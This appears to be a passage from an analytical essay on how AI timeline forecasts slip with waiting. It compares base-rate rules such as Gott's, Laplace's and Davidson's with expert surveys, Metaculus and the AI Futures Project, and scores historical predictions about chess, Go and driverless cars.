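This follows from the definition of the median. The chance of no arrival by m is always half the chance of no arrival by t, so both fall at the same proportional rate. The date slips slowly if the forecaster thinks arrival will be much more likely around the predicted date than it is now, and quickly if they think it will be less likely.

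The table compares four beliefs, with years counted from the start of the wait. The bell-shaped one has a standard deviation of five years.

| Belief | Predicted year, after 10 years of waiting | After 20 years | After 30 years | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, centered on year 20 | 20.1 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 0.07, then 0.6, then 0.9 |
| Equally likely in any of the first 40 years | 25 | 30 | 35 | 0.5 |
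| Constant 3.4 percent a year | 30 | 40 | 50 | 1 |
| Gott's rule | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2 |

A bell-shaped probability distribution over completion dates suits a well-understood project, such as a bridge under construction. If nobody expected the bridge before year fifteen, ten years without it should barely change the forecast. Once the expected date has passed, the forecast moves later by nearly a year for every year of waiting.

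Under Gott's rule, the predicted date after T years of waiting is the start date plus 2T. Counting from 1956, the rule gave a date of 1996 for AGI when applied in 1976, and it gives 2096 now. The date from Davidson's calendar-year model slips just as fast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, its median was 2255 in 1956 and is 2395 at the end of 2026. So even a cautious forecast can slip by 140 years in 70.

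Someone sure that a milestone has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year should always give a median forecast of twenty years from now. I. J. Good's forecast date for an ultraintelligent machine moved sixteen years later over eight years, which is the rate Gott's rule would produce. Two dates are too few to show whether Good reasoned that way or was confused.

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Someone who had said every year since 1956 that human-level AI was twenty years away would have given only a 9 percent chance of seventy years passing without it. A forecast of a hundred years would have given a 62 percent chance, so the record favors the longer forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 7. The first forecaster should by now have begun to doubt the 3.4 percent annual chance implied by a median of twenty years. As with the Lindy effect, that doubt moves the forecast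 date later by more than a year each year.

### What a forecaster can expect in advance

All these slip rates apply only if the milestone does not arrive. Before the wait begins, a forecaster also has to consider that it might, which imposes a different condition.

Suppose again that the milestone has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, which gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. After one year, there is a 96.6 percent chance that it hasn't arrived and the forecaster's probability for the original twenty-year period has fallen to 48.2 percent, and a 3.4 percent chance that it has arrived and the probability has risen to 100 percent. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is still 50 percent. The forecaster can therefore be almost certain of a small drop while expecting no change on average. A forecaster who expected the average to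 differ from 50 percent should already have changed the forecast.

The condition holds for probabilities and for average dates, but not for medians. In this example, the median date will probably move one year later but has a 3.4 percent chance of moving about twenty years earlier, so the expected shift is about 0.3 years later. A perfectly rational forecaster's median can therefore drift, which is a problem because most published AI forecasts are medians.

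Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the condition to the probability of an AI catastrophe. Many people became much more worried when an impressive new model came out, even if they had expected impressive new models. Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80 percent chance that a future model will be "scary smart", and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. This person's estimate today should be 42 percent. It will probably rise to 50, but that is consistent with an estimate of 42 now because a less likely but larger fall to 10 balances the rise. It would be a mistake to say 10 percent now and 50 percent when the model turns out as expected.

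This also limits how far a probability is likely to rise. A forecaster should give at most a 1/x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. So someone who gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 should give at most a one in four chance that they will ever raise that to 20 percent. If they think next year's models will probably be good enough to justify 20 percent, then 5 percent is too low today.

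Some predictable updates move toward an outcome the forecaster thinks is unlikely. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80 percent chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8 percent. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate of that risk to 10 percent, even though they will probably live.

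In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, then more than doubled it soon afterwards. If the first estimate was sound, an increase that large had less than a 50 percent chance. When this happens, Carlsmith advises admitting that the old number was wrong rather than holding the new one down for the sake of consistency. This seems right, since the condition is a check on today's forecast and gives no reason to stand by a bad one.

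In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader defends forecasters who repeatedly miss in the same direction. Economists have found that financial markets seem to revise their interest-rate forecasts in a predictable direction. The reader argues that a rational forecaster can do this too when the underlying trend changes slowly, because learning about the trend takes time. AI progress sped up in 2024, so some recent forecasts that put milestones too late may have been reasonable when people made them.

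### A test for too much movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the no-net-change condition into a test that needs only a series of stated probabilities. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

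If a probability changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rational forecaster expects p − p′ to average zero, so the whole expression also averages zero.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25 percent. If the first lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 (0.25²). If the first lands heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a total movement of 5/16 (0.25² + 0.5²). The average is 3/16, the same as 0.25 × 0.75.

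If a belief starts at 50 percent and ends in certainty, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Suppose a forecaster's yearly estimates of the chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030 are 50, 60, 40 and 70 percent, and then it arrives. The squared changes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.23. The forecaster changed direction twice, but the total is still about what we would expect.

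A single series fails the test only if it is very erratic. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a belief starting at 50 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of moving by more than about 2.07 in total, and their simulations suggest the true limit is nearer 1.31. Someone would have to swing between 30 and 70 percent about thirteen times to exceed 2.07. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated a similar limit for smaller swings, finding that a rational person has less than a 0.5 percent chance of going from 20 to 30 percent and back ten times in a row.

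Too little movement in a single series doesn't show whether the forecaster is stubborn or has simply seen nothing happen. In the example with a 3.4 percent yearly chance, if twenty years pass without the milestone, the probability falls from 50 percent to zero in small steps, and the total movement is only 0.013. If the milestone does arrive, the probability jumps, and the total movement averages about 0.49.

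The test becomes much stronger with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than there should have been. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. One possible reason is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

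Forecast dates, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of average forecasts could come from a rational person if nobody knows how uncertain that person was. If the uncertainty is known, the squared movements of the average date should add up to the expected fall in the forecast's variance. Someone with a standard deviation of ten years starts with a variance of 100, so two ten-year revisions, whose squares total 200, would be more movement than expected.

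### Thirty years, or twenty

Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, holds that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Alexander suggests that people might choose that number because it is too far off for anyone to ask which current research will succeed, but close enough that the forecaster needn't name some great obstacle. Many listeners will also live to see the date, though the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

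In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used the law to argue against Ajeya Cotra's forecast, whose median was 32 years away when she made it. In 2022 she revised the median to 18 years away, which departs greatly from the law, though partly because she used a lower threshold.

Armstrong and Sotala looked for a similar pattern in their 95 predictions and found that 34, or 36 percent, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They reported this as 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts, and called the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the labels were wrong because the column Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so experts who had used models or arguments were counted as non-experts.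 Combining the two groups avoids that problem.

Armstrong and Sotala also had to reduce each statement to one year, usually by taking the middle of a range, so a person who expects AI "within forty years" may count as predicting it in twenty. They tested another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

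They also inferred that recent forecasts probably shared the old errors, because 15 failed predictions had placed AI about as many years away as predictions in general did. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. A prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so the failures are mostly old predictions with short timelines. If the timelines in the whole collection are just as short, the newer predictions must include fewer long timelines than the older ones did, so the two groups would differ.

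Comparing predictions made in different years gives better evidence. In AI Impacts' edited collection, the year a prediction was made had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of years it gave until AI. People kept predicting that AI was about the same number of years away, so the typical predicted date moved about a year later each year. AI Impacts counts this as some evidence that they were not using information about a changing world, but adds that some reasonable priors would also put AI the same number of years away after time has passed. Most of the predictions come from the last two decades of the collection, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

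The predictions also came mostly from different people, who often had different things in mind, so a series of them can't show that any one forecaster's date slipped. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found the complaint about "twenty years" weak and was more concerned that "human-level AI" could mean anything from a near-perfect replica of a person to software that does a job more cheaply.

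### Milestone dates in 2016 and 2022

The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers are easier to compare, because both used the same wording for the same 32 milestones. Alexander calculated how far the median date for each milestone had moved in the six years between them, and the median shift was three years. Platt's law predicts a shift of six years, while the shift would have been zero if researchers had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new.

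Twenty-seven dates moved later and five moved earlier. The mean shift was only about one year because three of the five moved much earlier: publishable mathematical theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.

Someone who thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year up to some limit should have a slip rate of one half. But this reasoning applies only to milestones that had not yet arrived, so it can't justify the eight-year shift for poker.

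Round numbers may explain much of the shift. Of the 32 medians from 2022, 22 were exactly five or ten years ahead. Eight milestones went from ten years away in 2016 to five years away in 2022, so their forecast dates slipped by one year. Another five stayed at exactly five or ten years away, so their dates slipped by six years. When people answer in steps of five years, a three-year shift in the median is hard to interpret.

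The panels were also mostly different people. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that half the respondents gave a probability for a fixed number of years after the survey, so each new survey asked about different calendar years. To compare the surveys, analysts have to fit curves and combine them, and their choices can change the forecast date by more than it moved between surveys. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and used medians throughout, which gave an even-odds date of 2073. The published date for tasks alone was 2047.

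The researchers moved most of the smaller milestones later, but they moved the largest one, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, slightly earlier. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the date as 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2059 in the 2022 survey.

### The swings on Metaculus

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time. One popular question asks when a single AI will pass a Turing test, do well on a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. Alexander writes that the forecast started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. Around April 2022 it fell lower than before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then hardly changed it.

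Squaring the changes and adding them gives a rough test of whether the forecast moved too much. A fall of about 20 years, a rise of 15 and a fall of at least 15 give a total of at least 850. That would be normal for someone who began with a standard deviation of about 29 years, which is not absurd for an event 35 years away, and who was nearly certain of the date by the end. For that much movement to be normal, anyone still unsure in 2022 must have started with an even wider range. The test is rough because it treats the site's medians as averages.

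Many users attributed the 2022 drop to PaLM, a Google language model similar to GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. One user wrote that the results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. A predictable result can justify only a small revision. If a result had an 80 percent chance beforehand, seeing it can't raise any probability by more than a quarter of its previous value. A revision of 15 years or more suggests that the forecast had been wrong before PaLM, as one of the site's top forecasters complained at the time.

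Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently joined OpenAI, offered another explanation, which was that people often revise a forecast because big news prompts them to think about it more carefully. If so, the date of a swing reflects when people paid attention, and may have little to do with when the evidence appeared. The swings also don't show that any one person was inconsistent, since different users update at different times.

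### The AI Futures Project in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, and both have published their medians often enough to form a useful series. The table's AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the project's first update of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" to mean what they elsewhere call a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The Automated Coder is their lower threshold.

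| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First update of 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
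| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

(Lifland's 2030 was for a "superhuman coder", a similar but not identical milestone.)

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI date moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both dates slipped by more than three years per year of waiting, faster than any rate in the table of slip rates, so the passing of nine months can't be the main cause. Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's reasons included corrections to the group's forecasting model and early results from a new one.

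In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project, AI's coding ability had improved faster than they expected. They had assumed that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Lowering the requirement for a milestone is a different kind of update from learning that AI is approaching it faster.

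In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods in August, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on extrapolating revenue. For the first, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. All three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, though they had chosen the settings for all three themselves. Their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

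Some of the slippage newspapers reported was not real. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. When the AI 2027 group published its new model, The Guardian and others compared that year with the model's median-based date. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so the comparison showed a delay even where nobody had changed their forecast.

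Whether revisions of this size are too large depends on how uncertain each forecaster was. In August, Lifland gave an 80 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. A two-year change in the median is small compared with a range that wide. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so the same change would be a big surprise.

Their older forecasts moved much further, and almost always earlier. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and five revisions in a row brought it to 2031 by April 2025. He had deliberately adjusted his 2021 forecast for a bias toward early dates among people who work on AI, but by 2022 he thought he had badly underestimated progress on standard tests. Kokotajlo's forecasts imply a median of roughly 2070 in 2018, and his date was 2027 by the end of 2022. Each year that passes without AGI should push a forecast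 later, so revisions like these must come from other evidence or from rethinking the earlier forecast. Such revisions may also be unusual, because people whose dates moved from 2030 to 2070 are less likely to start an AI forecasting group.

In a better record, many forecasters would restate every few months their probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all the series is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about a dozen independent questions that start near 50 percent and get a definite answer.

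## Testing the rules on chess, Go and driverless cars

We can't yet tell which of the AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder was best, because it has not arrived. But computers have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, so we can go back to a year when each milestone was still unmet, work out what a rule would have predicted, and compare that with what happened.

### Chess from 1957 to 1997

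Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition", according to the text of the talk in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He said that several computers could then play only at a rudimentary level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a 1957 program at about 800 Elo points, roughly the level of a beginner, though the figure comes from a graph with no stated source. A professional has about 2200 points and the very best players have over 2800. A player with 200 points more than an opponent should win about three quarters of their games.

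Around the time Simon's ten years ran out, Mac Hack Six became the first program to have any success against people in tournaments. It won three games, drew three and lost twelve. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* puts its rating at about 1400, the level of a strong beginner.

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Donald Michie took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in 1978 by scoring 3½ points out of 5 against the program Chess 4.7. His method against computers was to "do nothing, but do it well" and wait for them to drift into bad positions.

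In 1984 Levy beat another program 4–0. The same year, experts on a conference panel disagreed about whether any machine would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Five years later, the machine Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, but it lost both its games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Several people named dates during those years. The first two below come from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn, which Whitley (1993) summarized in an online post.

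- In 1986 Levy took the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to the world champion's level. It got there in 1994.
- In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a computer chess championship gave their own estimates. The mean was 2005, leaving out anyone who did not give a finite answer.
- Kasparov said in 1989 that he would lose to a computer in five to ten years.
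- Levy wrote in 1990 that it would take twenty to twenty-five years, which was much later than his own graph implied.

The 1989 games led IBM to pay for a stronger machine, Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in 1996. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

### Go from 1968 to 2016

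Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program in 1968, and it could just beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Weaker Go players often start with a handicap of extra stones on the board. In 1998 strong players could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones, a handicap few people would ever take. From 1987 a Taiwanese foundation offered more than a million dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When the offer ended after 2001, no program had won a prize with a handicap of fewer than 11 stones.

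The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the journalist George Johnson in 1997, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. When Johnson asked him about the prediction again for a 2016 article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut replied that he had been "way off".

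For several years he seemed to be right. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Then researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to a win. Programs now played better with more computing power because they could simulate more games, and they began to beat professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps.

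| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan professional | 9 stones |
| 2010 | MoGo, Many Faces of Go | Professionals | 7 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9-dan professional | 4 stones |
| 2013 | Zen | Top professional | 3 stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | None |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | None |

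(Professional grades run from 1 dan to 9 dan, the highest.)

Experts disagreed about how long programs would take to close the last few stones of handicap. In *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years and that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but they gave no date. Coulom made his ten-year guess the same year. The game researcher Michael Bowling, asked in 2015, said it would take five years at most.

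The closest forecast came from extending a trend. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita used the past improvement of Go programs to predict that they would pass the best humans in four years, and he was off by one year. Brundage also notes that nobody had surveyed experts properly, so the common claim that they thought Go was a decade away rests on a few quotations.

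### How sudden the arrivals were

Even when a program improves steadily, its first win against the champion happens on a single day, so the milestone can feel sudden without any jump in ability. To find real jumps, AI Impacts measures how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance came, and looks for jumps of ten years or more. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump that large in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend, and it came when the association introduced faster test computers and a much better program at about the same time.

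The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so we can't tell from its list whether Deep Blue was a jump. Deep Blue had 256 processors and examined 200 million positions a second. The best program on the Swedish list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. If that comparison is fair, IBM's special machine may have brought the victory forward by several years.

AlphaGo was more of a jump. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". The handicap games give a rough estimate of its size. Programs needed nine stones in 2008 and three in 2013, a drop of 1.2 a year. In October 2015, the same month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Zen lost a match without handicap to a 6-dan amateur. On the scale computer-go.info uses, a 9-dan professional like Lee Sedol is three stones stronger than a 6-dan amateur. AlphaGo was therefore about three stones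 better in March 2016 than Zen had been five months earlier, which is two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. Brundage similarly thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule.

Much of the jump came from Google's willingness to spend. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs had, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, it was only slightly stronger than its rivals. Specialists in game AI generally agreed at a meeting about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

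Something similar happened in chess, where IBM joined in after programs started to beat grandmasters. A company is more likely to fund the last stage of work when the goal looks close, which raises the hazard rate just before the milestone is reached.

Larger jumps do happen in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) used a narrower count and found ten events that clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress. But AI Impacts looked for cases that might contain jumps, so jumps are probably much rarer in technology as a whole.

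### What Gott's rule would have said

The table gives the predictions of Gott's rule at several dates, counting from the end of 1956 for chess and the end of 1968 for Go.

| At the end of | Milestone | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Even odds by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Chess | 50% | 91% | 1958 |
| 1967 | Chess | 8% | 48% | 1978 |
| 1977 | Chess | 4.5% | 32% | 1998 |
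| 1987 | Chess | 3.1% | 24% | 2018 |
| 1996 | Chess | 2.4% | 20% | 2036 |
| 1997 | Go | 3.3% | 26% | 2026 |
| 2006 | Go | 2.6% | 21% | 2044 |
| 2014 | Go | 2.1% | 18% | 2060 |

The rule's forecast in 1957 was even more optimistic than Simon's. Forty years later, five months before Deep Blue won, its even-odds date was 2036. Its estimate of the chance of success within the next year kept falling until the year the computer won, because the rule takes into account only that another year has passed without success.

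In every case, Gott's even-odds date is twice as far from the start as the present is, so it is right only once, halfway through the wait. It is too early before that point and too late by a growing margin afterwards. The halfway point was early 1977 for chess and mid-1992 for Go.

Other rules that only count years have the same problem. Under Davidson's calendar-year model, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, a computer would have had a 1 in 340 chance of winning the chess title in 1997. However, he chose 1/300 for AGI and would presumably have chosen a higher number for chess. The probability in a threshold model changes in the right direction, because it rises as the remaining distance shrinks. In 1996 that distance was two points in a six-game match.

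However, a low chance just before arrival is not necessarily a mistake. If someone gives a milestone a 2 percent chance every year for about fifty years, it should arrive in one of those years, and the forecast for that year will look badly wrong. Anyone who checks the rule only at the end of 1996 or 2014 has picked those dates because they know what happened next. To judge the rule fairly, we have to check whether other forecasts made at the same time did better.

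### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the experts named dates without probabilities, so scoring them requires an assumption about how unsure they were. The simplest assumption gives every expert the same wide uncertainty as Gott's rule, with the predicted wait D in place of the age T. The chance of waiting at least t more years is then D/(D + t), so there is a 50% chance that the true wait is between D/3 and 3D. This is generous to Simon, who sounded much surer.

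The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better, and a score 0.7 higher means about twice the probability. At the end of 2014, for example, Coulom's ten years gives 2016 a probability of 10/11 − 10/12, or 7.6 percent, and a score of −2.6. Gott's rule gives 46/47 − 46/48, or 2.0 percent, and a score of −3.9.

The next table dates each forecast to the end of the year, uses the midpoint of any range, and counts 1997 and 2016 as the arrival years. Arrival is easier to forecast when it is closer, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

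| Year | Forecast | Predicted date | Score | Score of Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon, chess | 1967 | −5.5 | −7.4 |
| 1986 | Levy's trend, chess | 1994 | −3.8 | −4.0 |
| 1989 | Mean of the group of 43, chess | 2005 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| 1989 | Kasparov, chess | 1994–99 | −3.4 | −3.9 |
| 1990 | Levy's own guess, chess | 2010–15 | −3.6 | −3.9 |
| 1997 | Hut, Go | 2097 | −4.9 | −4.4 |
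| 2011 | Yamashita's trend, Go | 2015 | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| 2014 | Coulom, Go | 2024 | −2.6 | −3.9 |

Gott's rule beat only Hut. Even Coulom, whom people often cite as an expert who got it wrong, gave the right year almost four times the probability the rule did. His date was eight years too late, and the rule's even-odds date was 44 years too late. The first row is a little unfair to Gott, who would not apply his rule so soon after the start of a wait.

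For chess, forecasts in the late 1980s did only slightly better than Gott's rule, giving 1997 between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much probability. Trends and experts did about equally well. Rescored at the end of 1989, Levy's 1994 date gets −3.4, the same as Kasparov's forecast and slightly better than the group's. Levy would have done better to trust his graph, which was three years too early, than the date he gave in 1990, which was at least thirteen years too late.

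For Go, the trend did clearly better. As of the end of 2014, Yamashita's predicted date implied a 17 percent chance that the milestone would be reached in 2016, more than twice the chance implied by Coulom's. But progress had slowed since 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have revised the date if he had repeated the calculation.

The results for chess also depend on what counts as arrival. Deep Blue won one short match, which does not show that it was the better player overall. Suppose the milestone is instead a program rated higher than any human, which the Swedish list dates to 2006. The group of 43 then has the best score at the end of 1989, −4.2, followed by Gott's rule with −4.3 and Levy's trend with −4.5. The group's mean was a year off, while the trend was twelve years too early.

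A good trend line is also much easier to find afterwards. A straight line through chess ratings of 800 in 1957 and 1650 in 1973, roughly the level of the best programs then, reaches Kasparov's later rating of 2851 in about 1996. Similarly, the Go handicap wins from 2008 to 2013 point to a win without handicap around the end of 2015. But someone who knew the outcomes could have chosen these measures and years because they fit. From 1997 to 2001, Go programs were stuck at a handicap of 11 stones, and a line through those results would have supported Hut, because it would never have reached the professionals.

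Two board games are also a small sample, and they are in this comparison because computers eventually won. If programs had stalled just below champion level for decades, extrapolation would look much worse and Gott's rule much better. Games have clear rules, human opponents at every level and a rating after each match, so it was unusually easy to see how far the programs were behind the champion.

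### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are harder to score because they have arrived in some places and not in others. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did so in time. The forecasts Mitchell cites for about 2020, of ten million driverless cars and a million self-driving Teslas, also failed.

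The two dates Musk predicted were about three years apart, and he made the predictions two and a half years apart, so his slip rate seems to have been a little over one. But a single trip across the country is a different milestone from a million self-driving cars, so this is at best a rough example of slippage.

In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering driverless rides to the public near Phoenix. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis.

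These cars still can't drive everywhere a person can. Fortune reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction. One of them tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

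Using a survival function means assuming that a milestone, once reached, stays reached. Driverless freeway rides were available to Waymo's passengers in early November but were no longer available by the middle of the month. The date of the milestone also depends on whether a forecaster counts the first ride, the first year of reliable service or the millionth passenger.

If arrival means a public ride without a driver in at least one city, Brin's prediction was about three years too early. If it means a car that can replace a human driver on any ordinary road, his prediction was at least nine years too early, and the milestone still hasn't been reached. In a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the first version would count as an arrival in 2020 and the second as a censored case.

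The choice of what counts as arrival can even reverse which of two forecasts scores better. Suppose that at the end of 2016 an optimist gave driverless cars a 90 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2020. Gott's rule, counting from the start of Google's project in 2009, gave 36 percent. The optimist scores better if the rides near Phoenix count (−0.1 against −1.0 for the rule), but worse if the car has to be able to drive anywhere (−2.3 against −0.5).

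## What the methods say about transformative AI at the end of 2026

Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI yet, but we can compare the ones the methods give for the same period. We use the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036, and count 70 years without transformative AI since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

- Under Gott's rule, the chance of waiting at least ten more years is 70/80, so the chance of arrival is 12.5 percent.
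- A power law with α = 2 squares that fraction. The chance of waiting at least ten more years is (70/80)², or 0.77, which leaves 23 percent for arrival.
- Laplace's rule gives a 71/81 chance that ten more yearly trials all fail, so the chance of arrival is 12.3 percent.
- Davidson's rule, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, gives AI a 1/370 chance of arriving in 2027, 1/371 in 2028 if it has not arrived by then, and so on. The chance that all ten years fail is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 369/379, so the chance of arrival is 2.6 percent.

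| Rule | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2036 | Even odds by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott | 2.8% | 12.5% | 2096 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 5.5% | 23% | 2055 |
| Laplace, yearly trials | 2.7% | 12.3% | 2097 |
| Davidson, 1/300 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2395 |

The highest ten-year figure is about nine times the lowest, although all four use the same record. The difference comes from the rules' starting assumptions, before any failures are counted. A power law with α = 2 suits someone who thinks the yearly chance has grown in proportion to the time spent so far but doesn't know how high it is. A growing chance is more plausible for AI than a constant one, since computers and methods have improved greatly since 1956. Davidson's figure is low mainly because its starting value, 1/300, was already low.

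The rules also give the same figures for AI that replaces AI researchers, AI that does all office work and AI that transforms the economy, although forecasters who look at current AI often expect these milestones to come years apart.

### Restarting the clock

Many people would say the real wait began much later than 1956. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to similar methods. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3. If the wait began at the end of 2012, it has lasted 14 years, and Gott's method gives a 10/24, or 42 percent, chance of arrival by the end of 2036. If it began at the end of 2020, it has lasted six years, and the chance is 10/16, or 63 percent.

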